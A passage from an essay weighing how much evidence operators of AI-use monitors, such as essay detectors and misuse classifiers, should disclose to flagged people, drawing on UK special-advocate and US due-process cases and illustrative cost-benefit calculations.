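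The strongest reason for disclosure is that the person harmed by a mistake is often the only one with a motive to find it. An employer that rejects a good candidate because of a false record can hire someone else, so it loses little and may never notice. Michigan's agency had even less reason to look, because it collected money from the people it wrongly accused. A mistaken bank report does the customer little harm if investigators drop it, but a closed account can stop someone paying the rent, and the bank doesn't share that harm.

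MiDAS also shows how weak the case for secrecy can be in fraud detection. The review upheld about 18,700 of the unappealed findings and reversed about 44,100. Even if telling people what the agency suspected had let every guilty person escape, the state would have lost fewer correct findings than the wrong ones it could have avoided. In practice, most of the guilty would not have escaped, because their employers had already reported their wages and they could not change those records.

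The table applies these considerations to AI-use monitors.

| Monitor or decision | Could telling the person spoil an investigation? | Do people test it systematically? | Who pays for a wrong flag? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on a submitted essay | Rarely | Yes, including companies that sell humanizers | The student | Background checks |
| Monitor in a job test | Rarely, unless the applicant's identity is in doubt | Sometimes | The applicant | Background checks |
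| Misuse classifier, account closed | Sometimes | Sometimes | The user | Closing a bank account |
| Misuse classifier, case sent to the police | Often | Sometimes | The user, if the police act on it | Suspicious activity reports |

A student accused over an essay is in much the same position as an applicant with a bad background report. The evidence already exists, the student can't alter the essay, and they may have drafts that the university has never seen. A report on finished work also helps cheats far less than live access to a detector would. The Act's second step, giving the applicant a copy of the report before the decision, fits this case well.

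An AI company that closes an account is more like a bank than an employer, and it is sometimes dealing with organised criminals. Even so, the American rule for banks doesn't support a notice that gives only "cyber abuse" as the reason. A bank can tell a customer which payment worried it, and an AI company could likewise tell a user which conversation did, without mentioning any report to the police. The company might reasonably say less about a request for help building a weapon, but the developer OpenAI warned over an export tool poses no such danger.

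## Ways to show part of the evidence

American banks may discuss a suspicious payment with a customer but must keep secret any report they filed about it. Universities and AI companies could similarly share some of their evidence and withhold the rest. They can also learn from terrorism and national security cases, in which judges have had to decide how much of the secret evidence the accused must see.

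### What an innocent person and an evader each learn

Every form in the table depends on flagged people knowing that something has happened. When Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguards visible, it conceded that people should know at least this much.

| Form of disclosure | What an innocent person can do with it | What an evader learns |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the case | Look for records about a particular act and date | That the operator noticed that act |
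| The triggering item, without the score | Explain the passage, or show where it came from | Which request the monitor caught, and perhaps which it missed |
| The score, with error rates | Argue that the flag is weak evidence | How strongly the monitor reacted |
| Everything, once an investigation ends | Clear their record, but late | How an older version of the monitor worked |
| Everything, but only to a court, reviewer or representative | Rely on someone else to find the mistake | Whether the sanction stands |

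A summary of the evidence has to be specific to be useful. Suppose an AI company closes a developer's account because of a script for breaking into login pages. The developer can't answer a notice that gives only "cyber abuse" as the reason. If the notice also describes the script and gives the date, the developer can look up that day's work and send in the contract for the security test it was part of. An attacker who gets the same notice learns little about the classifier, because they already know what they asked for. But they learn that the company has noticed them, which could hurt an ongoing police investigation.

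The company can show the user the exact text that triggered the flag. A developer might then see that the passage came from an old file that the model had read, not from anything they typed. But an attacker who sent 50 versions of a request and sees that one of them led to the ban can guess that the other 49 went unnoticed. If the company blocks requests visibly, the attacker knows this anyway. The company can reduce the risk by showing a longer stretch of the conversation, or by including requests that the classifier missed and a human reviewer found.

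A score with error rates lets a student argue that the flag proves too little, but it doesn't help them explain why this essay scored high. Operators can safely publish error rates, because the rates don't show anyone how to reword a text to avoid a flag. They can also report the score only as "low", "medium" or "high", so that a cheat testing small revisions will usually see no change.

Delaying disclosure makes sense when a suspect might destroy evidence or flee. Under American wiretap law, a judge must notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days of its end unless investigators show good cause to postpone. Without a similar deadline, an AI company could describe an investigation as ongoing for years. An innocent user would stay banned in the meantime, and the evidence might disappear. Anthropic, for example, may delete a flagged conversation years before it deletes the score.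 An operator that delays disclosure should therefore preserve the evidence and preferably suspend the account instead of closing it.

Showing the evidence only to a trusted outsider gives the least information to people trying to evade the monitor. European data-protection law already provides for this when a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Governments have used this approach for longer, and with more at stake, against people they suspect of terrorism.

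### British special advocates and the gist rule

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the UK detained foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism. They could appeal to a special commission, which held part of each hearing without them. A security-cleared barrister, called a special advocate, saw the secret or "closed" evidence and argued on the detainee's behalf. After seeing this evidence, the advocate could not communicate with the detainee without the commission's permission.

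In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a case brought by eleven detainees, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that governments may keep some evidence secret but must tell detainees enough about the allegations for them to give the special advocate useful instructions. Lawyers call this minimum the gist of the case. The court gave the example of an allegation that someone attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. The detainee could answer this with an alibi without knowing who made the allegation. But a hearing is unfair if the detainee hears only general assertions and the decision depends "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed evidence.

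Four months later, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the rule in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). The case concerned three men under control orders, which at their strictest came close to house arrest. The government needed only reasonable grounds to suspect them of involvement in terrorism. One of the men, known as AE, had learned of an allegation that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree", but he could do little more than deny it. The judges allowed all three appeals.

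The government had argued that it need not disclose closed evidence so strong that no answer could make a difference. In the court below, Lord Justice Sedley had replied that it is "seductively easy" to think a case unanswerable after hearing only one side. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, thought experienced judges could have applied the government's exception without much risk of injustice. He still accepted the gist rule, partly because facts that look suspicious may have an innocent explanation that only the suspect can give. He added that suspects' families would resent unexplained sanctions, and that the public needs to see justice done.

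Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because the UK had to follow the European court, whose decision he considered wrong. In his experience, evidence that seems irrefutable to a tribunal usually is. He feared the rule would make it impossible to restrict dangerous people when the case against them had to stay secret.

Under the rule, ministers can still refuse to disclose the gist, but the judge can then stop them from relying on the evidence, and the order fails if that evidence was crucial. In an earlier case, Baroness Hale observed that authorities elsewhere, "if pushed", found they could disclose more than they had first thought.

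The rule doesn't cover every dispute. Lord Phillips limited it to consequences at least as severe as those of a control order, and left open whether it went further. In 2011, the UK Supreme Court accepted special advocates as a sufficient safeguard in a claim about security vetting at work, summarised in Employment Cases Update's *Home Office v Tariq*.

No court has applied the gist rule to an AI company, but it is a good test of a notice. A notice that says only "cyber abuse" is as hard to answer as "a considerable jihadi pedigree". One that gives the date and describes the request would pass, even without the score. A student accused of having a chatbot write a particular essay already knows the gist and can answer with any drafts they have. But if the only evidence is a detector's result, a student without drafts also needs to see that evidence to challenge it.

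### American rulings on partly secret evidence

American courts start from the documents rather than the gist. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four companies set up to build wind farms in Oregon, near a naval installation. A government committee decided that the purchase threatened national security, and the President ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had met officials and answered their questions but had never seen the evidence.

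The court held that due process entitled Ralls to notice of the decision, the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence. National security justified withholding only the classified part. The judges ruled for Ralls even though they weren't sure that a fairer process would have changed the President's mind. Ralls had been able to present its own case but not to address the government's concerns. The developer who explained a whole software project to OpenAI, without knowing which part had triggered the warning, had the same problem.

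Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the government then handed over a large amount of unclassified evidence and claimed executive privilege, a right to keep internal deliberations confidential, over parts of only two documents. This one case fits Baroness Hale's observation.

The Ninth Circuit's *Kashem v. Barr* (2019) concerned the No Fly List, which bars people suspected of posing a terrorist threat from commercial flights. Until 2015, travellers who complained got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. After a court found this unconstitutional, the government began sending listed travellers a letter confirming their status. On request, they get a second letter that names the criterion they met and may summarise the unclassified reasons.

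Four American citizens who stayed on the list argued that this was still too little. Three had received fairly detailed summaries, including an allegation of weapons training at a camp in Somalia. The fourth learned only that the government had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of a trip to Yemen in 2010.

The court held that travellers are normally entitled to all the reasons and to the unclassified evidence itself, not just a summary. The government may withhold a reason only if it is classified and truly affects national security, and only if no safer substitute, such as an unclassified summary or disclosure to a lawyer with security clearance, would work. It must also explain to the judge what it has withheld and why it could not use one of these substitutes.

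All four travellers still lost. The judges read the secret files and decided that even a summary of the fourth traveller's case would reveal too much, and that any mistakes had not changed the outcome for the others. The ACLU represented the travellers, and its page *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al* objects that the government still withholds its full reasons and any evidence in their favour. A British judge who considered the flight ban as serious as a control order would probably have made the government either tell the fourth traveller more or stop relying on the evidence.

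AI companies could adopt the American requirement to justify each omission. A company that wants to hide an item that triggered a flag would have to tell a reviewer why it can't show the flagged person a summary instead. The claim that disclosure would help attackers could be convincing for a request about making a virus more infectious, but much less so for an export tool.

### The limits of special advocates

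Special advocates can question whether evidence is reliable, point out contradictions and suggest innocent readings. But a judge quoted by the House of Lords pointed out that, without instructions, they cannot supply an explanation that only the accused knows. Someone reviewing the developer's account could notice that the script was in an old file, but could not know about the contract for the security test.

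Some of the strongest critics of closed hearings are special advocates. In 2021, 33 of them wrote a joint submission to an official review of the hearings. In an introduction in UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021), one of them says some unfairness is inherent in secret evidence and argues for keeping the rest to a minimum. The submission needed official clearance, which took 16 days and arrived six days before the deadline. The advocates also complained about objections to their speaking publicly about a system that almost no one else outside government has seen.

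Parliament had required the review to begin as soon as practicable after June 2018, but the government didn't commission it until 2021 or respond to it until May 2024. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) objected that ministers had rejected important recommendations and set no timetable for others. McCullough, who had represented one of the three men in the control order case, refused to work as a special advocate again until the government carried out the review's recommendations. According to The Pensive Quill's *Secret Justice Review* (2024), 25 practising special advocates had told the attorney general that they would take no new appointments until the government fixed the system's defects. Staffing and training were one point of dispute. In 2024, the UK government defended closed hearings as a proper balance between open justice and national security.

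Secrecy can also vary from one party to another. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a November 2026 judgment of the UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, concerned a dispute over whether the government had issued Apple with a secret order under surveillance law. Part of the hearing was public, another part excluded the campaign groups that had also sued, and a third excluded Apple as well. A barrister working for the tribunal argued on behalf of the excluded parties. The government had originally wanted to hide even the existence of Apple's claim, but the tribunal refused.

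An AI company could likewise show more to a user's lawyer than to the user. But if the company chose and paid the lawyer, users would have reason to doubt the lawyer's independence. In the detainees' cases, the Solicitor General, a member of the government, appointed the special advocates, but their public criticism suggests that this did not make them compliant.

### Weighing corrected mistakes against missed violations

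Lord Hoffmann wrote that "the figures matter" when a legal system decides how many guilty people to let go to protect one innocent person. An operator can ask the same question about disclosure. All the numbers in the following example are illustrative.

A monitor flags 1,000 people, of whom 200 are innocent. If the operator sends a bare notice, 20 of the innocent people clear themselves. If it also shows the triggering item, 120 do. Showing the item therefore prevents 100 wrongful sanctions, but it may help people commit violations that the monitor no longer catches. Disclosure is worthwhile if

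100 × harm of a wrongful sanction > extra undetected violations × harm of one violation

For an essay, suppose a wrongful sanction does 5 units of harm and an undetected violation does 1. The left side is then 500, so disclosure is worthwhile if it leads to fewer than 500 extra undetected violations. To reach 500, more than six in ten of the 800 cheats would each have to get away with one more AI-written essay because of what they saw. This seems unlikely, since anyone can use many of the detectors and each report covers an essay the student has already submitted, though students could pool their reports.

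For help with a biological weapon, suppose that wrongly closing an account does 1 unit of harm and a successful violation does 1,000. Disclosure would then prevent only 100 units of harm, a tenth of what one extra violation would do. The company should show the item only if it expects fewer than 0.1 extra successful violations, which means the chance of one is below roughly one in ten.

The table shows how the break-even number of extra violations changes with the assumptions.

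| Assumption | Essay | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 500 | 0.1 |
| Notice alone clears 80 innocent people, not 20 | 200 | 0.04 |
| A wrongful sanction does twice the harm | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 990 of the 1,000 are innocent, and the same shares clear themselves | 2,475 | 0.5 |

None of these changes makes disclosure worthwhile if it leads to one extra successful weapons request, and the essay limit stays in the hundreds or higher. The two cases differ by a factor of 5,000, entirely because of the harms assigned to them. An operator therefore has to state how bad each kind of mistake is, and measuring its false positive rate more precisely won't answer that. People will disagree about these values; a student who could lose a visa, for example, would not accept 5 as the harm of a wrongful expulsion.

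The number of people flagged also matters. The AI company in the earlier example wrongly flags about 100,000 people. If showing them the item cleared the same extra half, it would prevent 50,000 wrongful closures, and the formula would allow up to 50 successful weapons requests. Hardly anyone would agree to that, which suggests that 1,000 is far too low a value for the harm of helping someone build a biological weapon. With a value of one million, the limit would be 0.05 requests.

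The formula also leaves out the harm from violators who use the item to talk their way out of a sanction. If 50 of the 800 cheats did so, and each caused 1 unit of harm by getting off, the limit for the essay would fall from 500 to 450. Deterrence could raise the limit, if people who learn exactly what the monitor caught decide to stop.

### If an independent reviewer sees everything

Suppose instead that a reviewer reads each flagged person's whole file, including the score, and tells the person only the outcome. Suppose this raises the number of innocent people cleared from 20, with notice alone, to 70. If also showing everyone the triggering item would raise it to 120, disclosure now prevents only 50 more wrongful sanctions. The limit on extra violations for essays falls from 500 to 250, so a university could still reasonably show the item.

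The reviewer matters more in the weapons case, where the company has good reason not to show the item. The review prevents 50 units of harm and reveals almost nothing to an attacker. But the reviewer could also clear a real attacker by mistake, and one who then succeeded would do 1,000 units of harm. For the review to prevent more harm than it causes, the expected number of such successes across all 1,000 cases would have to stay below 0.05, so the company would want a reviewer who understands biology and doesn't clear doubtful cases.

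A reviewer can partly make up for special advocates' main weakness by asking the flagged person questions. For example, asking "What were you working on in early March, and for whom?" would prompt the developer to send the contract without revealing which passage the classifier caught. If such questions raised the number cleared from 70 to 110, showing everyone the item would help only 10 more people, and the limit for essays would fall to 50. An attacker would also learn something from the questions, so the reviewer would have to keep them broad in a weapons case.

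Reviewing 1,000 cases at half an hour each would take 500 hours, while a university can send a student the detector's report in a minute. For most essays, showing the report is the faster way to correct mistakes. An AI company could save reviewers' time by showing most users the item that triggered the flag and using reviewers only when it withholds that item.

A reviewer also needs the case file, which Meta rarely supplied when Appeals Centre Europe reviewed suspended accounts. When a file is missing, the Centre can decide for the user, much as British judges can disregard evidence that ministers refuse to disclose. But an AI company is unlikely to restore a suspected weapon builder's account because it missed a deadline to send the file. In those cases, the reviewer would need direct access to the company's records.
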